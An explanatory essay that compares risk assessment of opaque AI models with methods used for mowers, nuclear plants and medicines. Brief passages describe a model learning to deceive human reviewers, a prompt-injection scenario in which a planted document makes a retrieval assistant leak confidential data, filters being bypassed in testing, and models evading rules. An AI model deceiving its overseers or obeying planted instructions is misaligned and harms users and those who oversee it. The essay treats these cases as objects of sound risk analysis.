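# Should black-box AI systems be assessed for risk like other technologies?

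## What is a risk assessment, and what makes an AI system a black box?

A risk assessment is a procedure for deciding whether something is safe enough to use. Assessors look for ways it could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how bad each harm would be, and judge whether the risk is tolerable. Engineers and regulators apply versions of this procedure to aircraft, power stations, medicines and household goods. Unlike the makers of most of these products, the makers of many artificial intelligence (AI) systems train them on data instead of designing them part by part, and cannot fully explain how they reach their outputs. An AI system is a black box if people cannot understand it even with full access to its insides. People disagree about whether the ordinary procedure still works on such systems.

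### Hazard, likelihood, severity

A hazard is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm. The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019) use a ladder as the example. Someone could fall off any ladder, and no design removes that hazard. Most people climb ladders without falling, though, and care lowers the likelihood of harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity.

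A risk assessment has to consider both how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The guidelines illustrate this with a badly made hammer. If the head breaks, a splinter can blind the user. If the grip breaks, the injury is milder, but a very weak grip may break far more often.

People compare the risk estimate with an acceptance criterion, which is the rule for how much risk is tolerable in a given use. They can also use it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

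### The steps, with a lawn mower

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells employers to assess risk by identifying hazards, deciding how likely and how serious the harm could be, and then eliminating the hazard or controlling the risk. The US government's published reasoning for its 1979 safety standard for walk-behind power mowers shows the same steps in more detail.

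The hazard is the mower's spinning blade. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *§ 1205.8 Findings* (2013), which reproduce the 1979 reasoning, blades caused about 77,000 injuries a year, including 7,300 finger amputations and 2,600 toe amputations. The Commission also knew how these injuries happened. People touched the blade by accident while standing near the mower, or reached in to do some job, wrongly believing that their hand or foot would stay clear.

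An assessor needs a scale to turn such a record into a level of risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out the European Union's current method. National authorities write out a harm scenario, the chain of events that leads from hazard to injury, then assign each link a probability and multiply the probabilities together. The American figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Manufacturers sold about 5.4 million walk-behind mowers in 1978. If sales held steady, 77,000 injuries a year means about one blade injury for every 70 mowers over their working lives. About one injury in eight was an amputation, which gives roughly one amputation for every 550 mowers (1/70 × 1/8).

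The EU method grades severity from 1, where first aid is enough, to 4, where the harm is life-threatening or heavily disabling. A grid then combines severity with probability. If an assessor grades a lost finger or toe as 3, which covers permanent loss of function, the result is "serious", the highest risk level. Cuts were five times as common, about 1 in 105 over a mower's life, but if first aid was enough for all of them, the result would be "low". That estimate is close to a boundary, because a probability above 1 in 100 would make the risk "medium". The European Commission's older guidelines advise assessors who lack precise data to repeat the calculation with higher and lower values to see whether the risk level changes. If several scenarios give different risk levels, the highest is used for the product.

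The next step is to reduce the risk. The US standard requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the control. The Commission also required a power restart on mowers that stop the blade by stopping the engine, because people tired of restarting by hand would be tempted to disable the control. It expected these measures, together with the foot shields that the standard also requires, to prevent or make less severe about 60,000 of the 77,000 yearly injuries, and to prevent about 8,300 of the 9,900 amputations. That would lower the probability of amputation from 1 in 550 to about 1 in 3,400, and its risk level on the European grid from "serious" to "high".

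Deciding whether that is good enough takes more than arithmetic. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to find that its mower rule was reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the injuries against the rule's effect on the mower's usefulness, price and availability. The Commission adopted blade-stop requirements that would add about $167 million a year to what buyers paid and save about $165 million a year in injury costs, not counting pain and suffering.

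A manufacturer could set all this out as a safety case. The claim would be that the mower is safe enough for cutting household lawns. The argument would be that a stopped blade does not cut and that this blade stops before a hand is likely to reach it. The evidence would include timed tests on mowers from the production line. Testing a few mowers can be enough for a whole batch because they are essentially identical in the parts that matter.

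Risk assessment continues after a product is sold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Power Lawn Mowers* reports that US emergency rooms treated an average of 35,000 people a year for walk-behind mower injuries from 2013 to 2015. That count includes every kind of mower injury, so it does not measure how well the blade rule worked, but a regulator who tracks it would notice a sudden rise. A new product has no such record, and the European Commission's guidelines warn against assuming that a product with no history of accidents is low-risk.

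### Why nobody writes a trained model's rules

Most modern AI systems contain a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of connected processing units, or "neurons". The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A network with many layers is called a deep network.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out effectively random. Developers feed the network an example and compare its output with the output they wanted. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the wanted output is the piece of text that came next. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. Then they refine the model with further training,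 for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

People choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but nobody writes a rule such as "if the scan shows a bright spot with ragged edges, report a tumour". Whatever serves in place of such rules forms in the weights during training. In a network for images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper ones to faces or objects, though nobody programmed them to. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's Claude models learn arrive "inscrutable to us".

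### A coefficient that anyone can read

Learning from data does not by itself make a model unreadable. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, begins with about the simplest model that data can produce, a linear regression with one input:

y = a + bx + ε

Suppose an engineer fits this line to test results for mowers, with x as the blade's speed in revolutions per minute and y as its stopping time in seconds, and gets a = 0.4 and b = 0.0008. The last term, ε, is the variation in stopping time that speed does not predict. The value of b comes from data, as a network's weights do, but anyone can see that it means every extra 100 revolutions per minute adds 0.08 seconds to the predicted stopping time. Anyone can also work out that the predicted time exceeds the legal limit of three seconds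 above 3,250 revolutions per minute.

Leslie traces this clarity to three properties. The output changes at a constant rate, it either never falls or never rises as an input increases, and there are few enough inputs for a person to hold the whole model in mind. Deep networks generally have none of the three. Even a single artificial neuron can lack the first. For example, a neuron with two inputs might compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is the difference between them or zero, whichever is larger. If x₁ is bigger than x₂, raising it by one raises the output by one. If x₁ is far smaller, raising it by one does nothing. The effect of x₁ therefore depends on x₂ and can't be given as a single number. A deep network passes the outputs of thousands of such neurons through successive layers, until the effect of each input depends on most of the others. Each weight is an exact number, like b, but a person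 who looks one up learns almost nothing about what the model will do.

Leslie distinguishes formal explanations of a model from semantic ones. Every model is transparent in the formal sense. Even a network with a hundred million weights is a fixed series of calculations, and anyone who has the file can inspect each of them, which is why people sometimes speak of a "mathematical glass box". A semantic explanation describes what part each component plays in turning a given input into an output. For the regression, one sentence about stopping times is enough. For a deep network, the formal explanation is complete but most of the semantic one is missing. Leslie's guide, which also has a procedure for deciding when to use black-box models, defines them as models whose workings and rationale are "opaque or inaccessible to human understanding". The definition covers neural networks and some older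 methods, such as random forests, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees.

Opacity in this sense is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood", which implies that they are partly understood, and researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to explain the rest.

### Secret, complex, or tested from outside

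People also use "black box" for systems that are merely secret. COMPAS is a commercial product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the formula is probably not complicated, and reports that a model of three short rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. If the formula is indeed simple, publishing it would be enough to let people understand how COMPAS makes its predictions.

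Publishing a deep network does not make it understandable. Some developers release the weights of their language models for anyone to download, but people with a complete copy still cannot tell how the model works. Disclosure does help, because, as Rudin points out, outsiders at least know which variables go into a complicated public model and what form it has, whereas they may not even be able to query a secret one. Many commercial language models are both complex and secret. A regulator can remove the secrecy by demanding access, but it cannot demand an understanding that the developer also lacks.

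Black-box testing, by contrast, is a method in which the tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without looking inside. An inspector who releases a mower's handle and times how long the blade takes to stop is doing black-box testing, even though he could take the mower apart. Programmers also test software this way when they could read the code instead. With a black-box system, testers can read little or none of the mechanism.

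### Predictors, general-purpose models and agents

How well people understand a system is separate from what it does. COMPAS is a single-task predictor that takes in facts of a fixed kind and returns one kind of answer, so an assessor can list the people who will use it, the decisions they will base on it and the ways a wrong answer would hurt someone.

A general-purpose model has no fixed task. The same language model may draft a letter, summarise a medical record and write computer code, for users its developer never meets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters for assessment because a company can build a safe or an unsafe product on the same model.

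An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. When a model only makes predictions, its mistakes cause harm when a person acts on them, and that person may notice the mistake first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people have less chance to step in before harm is done with an agent, because it can act on its own mistakes.

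A system can be broad or autonomous without being opaque. A spreadsheet has no fixed task, and a share-trading program can lose a fortune before anyone intervenes, even if a programmer wrote every line of it. Opacity may therefore be only part of the reason a language-model agent is hard to assess. Even if researchers fully understood the model, it would still have a wide range of uses and act without asking for approval.

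A system whose workings nobody can explain could be assessed for risk in three ways. The first is to assess it like a mower, a medicine or an aircraft, on the view that assessors have always judged products by the harm they do and that the usual steps and thresholds are adequate. The second is to keep the steps but adapt them, using other evidence in place of an explanation and wider margins where the evidence is thin. The third is to create a separate assessment with its own rules, which makes sense only if AI is an exception among technologies.

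## Which steps of an ordinary risk assessment depend on knowing how the thing works?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission could estimate the likelihood of mower injuries by counting them. The designers of a new reactor or spacecraft have no accidents to count, so they calculate the likelihood of one from how likely each part is to fail. This requires knowing what the parts are, what each should do, how often each fails, and whether they fail independently. Other steps require much less knowledge of how the system works. Anyone can see that a chatbot might tell a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, and a doctor can judge how bad that would be, without knowing anything about the chatbot's weights.

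A new AI model also has no accident record, so its assessors would like to calculate its risk the way a reactor designer does. Engineers have several methods for this, which require different amounts of knowledge about the system.

### Listing the parts that can fail

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each component of a system could fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the rest of the system and how to prevent it. For a water pump, they might write that the seal can leak because the rubber wears, that the pressure then drops, and that replacing the seal every year prevents this. In an extended version, they also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and use the scores to decide which failures to tackle first.

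The failure frequencies come from experience with similar parts. Pumps of the same make wear out in similar ways, so a manufacturer can count how many fail in a year. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that FMEA and similar hardware methods assume random failures of this kind, and that even ordinary software breaks this assumption. Her example is a program in which two simultaneous processes wrongly use the same variable. The mistake is in the design and not caused by wear, so every copy of the program contains it and only a design change removes it.

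Software engineers concentrate on how a program is made. Safety standards require more rigorous checks when a failure could do more harm, up to mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. Khlaaf argues that these checks do not carry over to machine learning, because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". An engineer could prove that a training program adjusts the weights exactly as intended and still not know whether the finished model gives safe medical advice.

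Analysts can still fill in an FMEA row for a model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the component is the training that rewards answers people prefer. The failure is that the model learns to deceive, the cause is that reviewers reward answers that trick them, and the effect is that the model later takes harmful actions. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the frequency as "low but non-zero". The row is useful for recording a concern, and a developer could act on it by changing how reviewers work. But the component is a training procedure, not a part of the finished model, and the frequency rating does not come from counting failures.

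### Two pumps and a shared cause

To build a fault tree, an engineer writes the accident at the top and, below it, the failures that would cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures that are each enough on their own.

Suppose a plant has two backup cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The plant loses its backup cooling only if both fail, so the tree has an AND gate. If the pumps fail independently, the engineer multiplies:

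0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood in the pump room. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The tree now needs an OR gate, because the pumps can fail together or separately:

shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

separate failures: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081

total: about 0.00108, or about 1 in 900

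Losing both pumps is now almost eleven times as likely. A third identical pump would hardly help, since the flood would stop it too.

The difference can determine whether the plant is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the main pump stops once in ten years and every complete loss of cooling kills someone, the yearly risk with independent backups is 1 in 100,000, which lies between the two limits. With the shared cause, it is about 1 in 9,000, which is unacceptable.

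An engineer finds the shared cause by seeing that both pumps stand in the same basement. A tester who tried each pump separately would measure a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each and miss the shared cause. To find it without inspecting the plant, he would have to test the two together thousands of times, including during floods.

### Why the tree stops at the model

Suppose the accident at the top of the tree is that a language model tells a patient that a dangerous dose is safe. The next row should list the part failures that could cause this, but the only parts available are weights, neurons and layers. None of them has failed when the model gives the wrong dose, because the computer has carried out every multiplication correctly. Nobody has a specification for a single neuron, so an analyst can't say that it departed from one. The same neurons also help to produce correct answers to other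 questions, and each layer takes its input from the layer before, so the analyst has no failure rates to enter and no independent events whose probabilities could be multiplied. He could draw the whole calculation as a diagram, but that would only repeat what Leslie calls the formal explanation, with billions of entries and no cause identified in any of them.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) contrasts neural networks with an electricity network. An assessor can map how the electricity network's generators, transformers and breakers connect, then combine their known failure rates. According to the paper, neural networks do not lend themselves to this analysis, despite the efforts of interpretability researchers. The paper also compares a modern AI system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. That comparison fits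 a model that its developer keeps updating. If the weights stay fixed, so does the logic, and surprises come from untested inputs.

Analysts can still draw a tree around a model by treating the whole model as one part. Suppose a developer adds a second neural network to filter the model's answers. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter misses it. If each fails on 1 in 100 harmful requests, the pump calculation gives 1 in 10,000 for independent failures, about 1 in 900 if a tenth of failures have a shared cause, and about 1 in 110 if nine tenths do. An engineer can narrow this range for pumps by checking whether they share a basement, but nobody can trace what two networks trained on similar text have in common, so the figure has to come from testing them together.

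Attackers make even that figure unstable. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail uses what he has learned to write the next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent draws from a fixed distribution will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Attackers also adapt in this way against the best-understood software, so this problem would remain even if researchers understood how the model works.

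### What reactor assessors have to work with

Probabilistic risk assessment combines many fault trees with event trees to produce an estimate for a whole installation. An event tree works forwards from an initial event, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees supply the probability at each branch.

Wisakanto and colleagues trace the rise of probabilistic risk assessment to the Apollo space programme. According to Touzet and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply it systematically in nuclear power. Four years later, a chain of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Older methods had struggled to predict that kind of accident, but the new one was well suited to it. Modern nuclear assessments can cover thousands of accident sequences. They estimate how often the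 reactor core would be damaged, how likely it is that the containment building would then release radioactive material, and how the release would affect people and the environment.

The probabilities in an ordinary risk assessment come from operating records, component tests and expert judgement, so the use of judgement is not in itself an objection to an assessment of AI. But experts assessing a reactor use judgement to fill gaps between measured failure rates, and few such rates are available for a neural network.

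Nuclear regulators also require an analysis that uses no probabilities. Designers take a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a break in a large coolant pipe, and assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same moment. They then show that the reactor stays within set limits, for instance on fuel temperature. This analysis depends even more on understanding the reactor, because designers use physical laws to predict what it will do. Touzet and colleagues argue that nobody can do the same for advanced AI. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to list every credible accident. Models sometimes find ways around their rules. Nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a system.

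### Control without failure rates

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that interactions between the parts of a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot or a government inspector. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the controllers and their connections, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and works out how each could come about.

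Suppose the plant's owner uses a neural network to control the backup pumps. The analyst can list the network's dangerous failures and write requirements for the rest of the plant without knowing how often the network makes mistakes, or why. It would be dangerous for the network to fail to start the pumps after the main pump has stopped, to start them too late, to start one while a mechanic has his hands in it, or to stop them before the plant has cooled. The requirements follow from this list. A temperature switch must start the pumps at a fixed limit even if the network does nothing, and a mechanic must be able to cut the power to the pump he is repairing.

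Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar analysis for the release of a language model. The controllers include an automatic checker that compares answers with the company's rules and a team that monitors the model after release. The unsafe command occurs when the checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol and a human overrides it too late. From this an analyst could conclude that some answers should wait until a person has looked at them.

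Of the classical methods, STPA loses the least when a system's inner workings are unreadable, but its last step still suffers. In that step, the analyst works out why a controller would give an unsafe command. He can trace a thermostat's wiring or ask a pilot what she believed was happening. For a neural network, he can list conditions that might confuse it, such as a broken sensor, but he can't tell whether the list is complete. STPA also produces no probability, so nobody can compare its result with a limit such as 1 in 10,000 per year. The pump controller has only a few commands to examine, while an agent with a web browser and a company's email account has far more than anyone could write down.

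### An assessment needs a stated use

Khlaaf argues that borrowed methods fail unless someone specifies where and how the system will operate. Makers of self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the car should work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. General-purpose models are much closer to a generic vehicle, and Khlaaf calls evaluating their risk intractable because they have so many applications.

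A defined context lets an assessor write requirements that people can check from outside the system. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the designers of a self-driving car want it to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An inspector can measure that without examining the car's neural network. The example also shows why Khlaaf objects to equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended. A car that always reached the correct lane by forcing other drivers to brake would do what its designers intended, but it would be dangerous.

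Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each intended use of a model. The assessor records the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through sensors or training data), the groups that could suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake. This makes it easier to find hazards and judge their severity. It does not give their likelihood, which Khlaaf leaves outside the scope of her paper and calls an open problem. In her illustration of a language model that produces biased text, the likelihood runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a hundredfold range.

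Ziosi and colleagues, in a review of unsolved problems in managing risk from the most advanced models, confirm that an assessment's scope is hard to define. Companies adapt one model for many sectors, which blurs the line between its producers and its users, and there is little guidance on where one company's assessment should end and another's begin. The reviewers class this as a challenge to established risk management, but they class the failure to consider foreseeable misuse as a shortcoming in implementation. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although nothing about neural networks prevents them from trying.

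The scope of an assessment is hard to set because these models have so many uses, not because they are opaque. Khlaaf's remedy suits a hospital or bank that builds one product on a model and can state the product's purpose. It helps less with criminals, who will not keep to the stated use.

### Hazards without a parts list

Wisakanto and colleagues try to assess a general-purpose system across its many uses. They start with what the system can do because they cannot start with its parts. Their assessors go through a catalogue with four headings: the system's capabilities, such as planning; its knowledge of dangerous fields, such as biochemistry; its affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let it act, such as an open internet connection; and the areas of life where harm could occur, from people's bodies to ecosystems.

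For each entry, the assessors suppose that it is as strong as it plausibly could be in this system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm the system causes by succeeding, such as by inventing an effective fraud, and harm it causes by failing, such as by misjudging a financial market. The authors think ordinary measures such as accuracy detect the failures more easily than the harmful successes. The assessors can also look at combinations. For example, skill at reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may together allow an attack that would be impossible if any one were missing.

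They then trace a pathway from the system to the harm. The paper's example is an assistant that looks up documents before it answers. Its capability is adding outside documents to its store, and the hazard is that an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores this document. Later, while answering a routine question, it retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to the attacker. The harm is to people's privacy. An assessor can examine every step from outside, for instance by planting a harmless document and seeing what the assistant does.

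Assessors can build such a chain forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. An engineer with a complete parts list can hope to include every combination of failures that would stop the cooling, but Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can enumerate all the ways in which AI could cause harm, and they describe their method as sampling. The headline figure in their report card is therefore the highest risk level among the scenarios, not a total. Searching harder can raise this figure but not lower it, so a careful developer may look worse than a careless one. The framework records how deep each assessment went, which helps readers compare assessments of similar depth.

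### Likelihood in powers of ten

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors split it into steps. The authors give a simplified formula for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessors then place the result in a band. Most bands span a factor of ten, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They place the severity on a scale of six levels, which begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money and other kinds of damage. A grid turns the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of the grid looks like this:

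| Likelihood over the period assessed | At least 700 deaths | At least 500 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 6 |

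Suppose an assessor estimates the probabilities of the three steps as 3 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10. The scenario then has a probability of 3 in 1,000, and if it would kill at least 700 people, its risk level is 5. If every guess was three times too low, the true probability is about 1 in 12 and the level should be 6. If every guess was three times too high, the probability is 1 in 9,000 and the level should be 4. Modest errors in the three guesses produce a more than 700-fold range of probabilities, but the risk level moves by only one in either direction because the scale is coarse, not because the guesses are accurate.

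Likelihood hardly affects the score for the most severe harms. A scenario that would kill 500 million people gets at least a 6 even at odds of 1 in 100 million. A scenario that would kill 700 people at odds of 1 in 12 also gets a 6. The first scenario scores lower only if the assessors put it in the lowest likelihood band, whose examples are provably impossible events and perpetual motion machines. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the assessors list the scenario at all. Wisakanto and colleagues largely accept this, and write that for global catastrophes their framework is valuable less for precise probabilities than for a structured way to think about how the harm could happen.

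### How much of a band is evidence?

Some of the numbers that go into a band can be measured. In one example, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor has to judge how closely the test resembled the situation in the scenario, and record the result as partial evidence instead of simply entering 30%. Tests can also show that a capability exists more easily than they can show that it doesn't, since the testers may have failed to bring it out.

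The other two factors in the formula concern criminals and society's defences. Evidence about them might come from police records or past disasters, but not from the model's weights. If researchers could explain every neuron, an assessor would know much more about what the model can do and how it would respond to an unfamiliar request, but would still have to guess how many people would try to misuse it and whether anyone would stop them.

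Wisakanto and colleagues try to make this guesswork more disciplined. Assessors write down their evidence and assumptions. Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. They acknowledge that people are bad at telling one very small probability from another, that there is little data on rare events to check estimates against, and that a second assessment may not reproduce the first. When Wisakanto and colleagues published, their workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and they left the consistency of results between assessors for later studies. Nobody has yet shown how often the true value falls inside a band, even one whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit. For now, the bands are best read as organised judgement, with measurements at some of the steps.

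Touzet and colleagues (December 2025) credit Wisakanto and colleagues with linking scenarios to estimates, which most work on AI risk keeps separate. Many developers only measure what a model can do and set a capability threshold above which they take extra precautions. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that determine how large the risk is.

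The two proposals treat uncertainty differently. If one expert puts a scenario at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, and they still disagree after discussion, a team that follows Wisakanto and colleagues keeps the higher figure. Touzet and colleagues would rather show decision-makers the spread, ideally as curves showing the probability of each amount of damage according to different experts or data. They also want assessors to model how the steps depend on each other, for example with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. This addresses the mistake in the pump example, where the engineer multiplied the probabilities of two events that were not independent. But someone still has to estimate how strong each dependence is, and for a new model that estimate will often be an expert's opinion.

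Touzet and colleagues describe one way to tie expert opinions to measurements. In 2025 Murray showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack. The experts' answers are still judgements, but because they are tied to measured abilities, other people can see which tasks each answer was based on and revise it when a model solves harder ones.

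For some harms, Touzet and colleagues think that no estimate is enough, because the probability "must be zero". They surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. The strictest case is SUBSAFE, the United States Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight. It does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them, and requires evidence from observations, measurements or tests. But other industries do not achieve zero risk. The British nuclear limits allow a small risk of death, and a calculation that a reactor will survive a burst pipe depends on its assumptions being right. A more modest version of the argument is that engineers should be able to show that the system withstands a stated list of severe accidents. Touzet and colleagues conclude that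 developers cannot yet show this for advanced AI, and call for research on systems that engineers could prove safe.

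## Do we not already rely on medicines and experts that nobody can fully explain?

Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from its parts because they cannot build a thousand reactors and count how many melt down. Drug companies can test a new drug more directly, by giving it to several thousand people, giving a placebo or an older drug to several thousand others, and comparing the results. This method works even if nobody knows how the drug acts. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium, also in use for decades, steadies people's moods.

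If regulators accept drugs that nobody can fully explain, opacity alone may be no reason to treat an AI system differently. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They name the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of those who think it need not be. London argued in 2019 that doctors often know that a treatment works before anyone knows why, and that careful testing is better evidence than a plausible theory. A doctor who insists on an explanation may also have to settle for a less accurate model, which harms patients.

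Plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the treated group developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

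### How many drugs nobody can explain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know how its drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for finding drug mechanisms, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug whose action is still unclear.

*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that the mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs (8.4%) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 (2.8%) that the European Medicines Agency approved. A drug's target is the molecule in the body on which it acts. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* found no known target for 61 of the 361 new drugs (17%) that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2015.

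Unexplained drugs are therefore a minority, though by Lau and Seifert's count the FDA approves four or five a year. These figures probably understate how much is unknown, because researchers may know which molecule a drug blocks and still be far from knowing why the patient feels better.

A known mechanism is also weak evidence that a drug will help. London cites figures showing that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the large final trials fail there. Developers had a theory of how most of these drugs would work. Regulators can accept a drug without an explanation because so many candidates fail the trials. Passing a test that nearly every AI system passed would not justify the same confidence.

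### What a randomised trial establishes

Suppose 10,000 heart patients join a trial, and a computer assigns half of them at random to a new drug and half to a placebo. After a year, 500 of the 5,000 on the placebo have died, and 400 of the 5,000 on the drug. The difference in the death rate is:

0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

Some of this could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the researchers repeated the trial, is:

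√(0.10 × 0.90 / 5,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0057

The usual 95% range is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the drug probably lowered the death rate by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

Random assignment lets the researchers conclude that the drug reduced deaths without knowing how it did so. It makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so the drug is the only systematic difference between them.

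However, the conclusion concerns only an average effect on these patients, at this dose, over one year. The trial can't show which patients the drug saved, and it may miss a rare side effect. It also provides no direct evidence about people who were not in it.

### Why doctors apply the result to other people

But doctors give the drug to millions of people who were not in the trial. They can do this because of several facts about drugs that doctors rarely need to mention.

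A lithium tablet made this year contains the same lithium as the tablets in the old trials. A trained model can be even more consistent than a drug, since every copy of its weights is identical. But if the developer retrains the model on new data, or trains it again from different starting weights, the result may behave differently from the earlier version that was tested.

Human bodies also resemble one another. A patient who is slightly heavier than anyone in the trial will probably respond much as the others did. Doctors know roughly where this stops being true, and take more care with patients who are very old, pregnant or ill with something else. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which cases a neural network will treat alike. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, retell a well-known example of a model that separated photographs of wolves and huskies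 perfectly by detecting snow in the background. The model would have failed on a wolf standing on grass, which a person would easily recognize.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. Testers could have exposed the snow problem without seeing inside the model by including wolves on grass, but they would have had to think of that test. A medical model could similarly rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and do well until another hospital starts using it.

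A drug trial also specifies a dose and a use. A model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease can have a label much like a drug's, which names the cameras, the patients and the disease it covers. A general-purpose model has no such label, and its users can ask it anything. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs outside their approved uses, but they can tell from the label when they are doing so.

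London's proposals respect these limits. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, discourage other uses, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and check it again as clinical practice changes. His argument supports approving an opaque diagnostic tool, but gives little support to releasing an opaque model for every purpose at once.

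### What a doctor knows when prescribing lithium

Critics have also attacked the lithium comparison. Nobody can explain how lithium steadies mood, but a psychiatrist can explain why a particular patient should take it. The patient has unstable moods, people of similar age took part in the trials, and a certain share of them improved. If the patient were much older than anyone in the trials, the psychiatrist might decide differently. When a black-box model recommends a treatment, the doctor may get a probability of success, but neither she nor anyone else can explain which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

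A doctor could still use the model like a spellchecker, confirming its suggestions from her own knowledge. But this rules out the cases where the model would be most valuable, when it finds something that no doctor could have found or can check.

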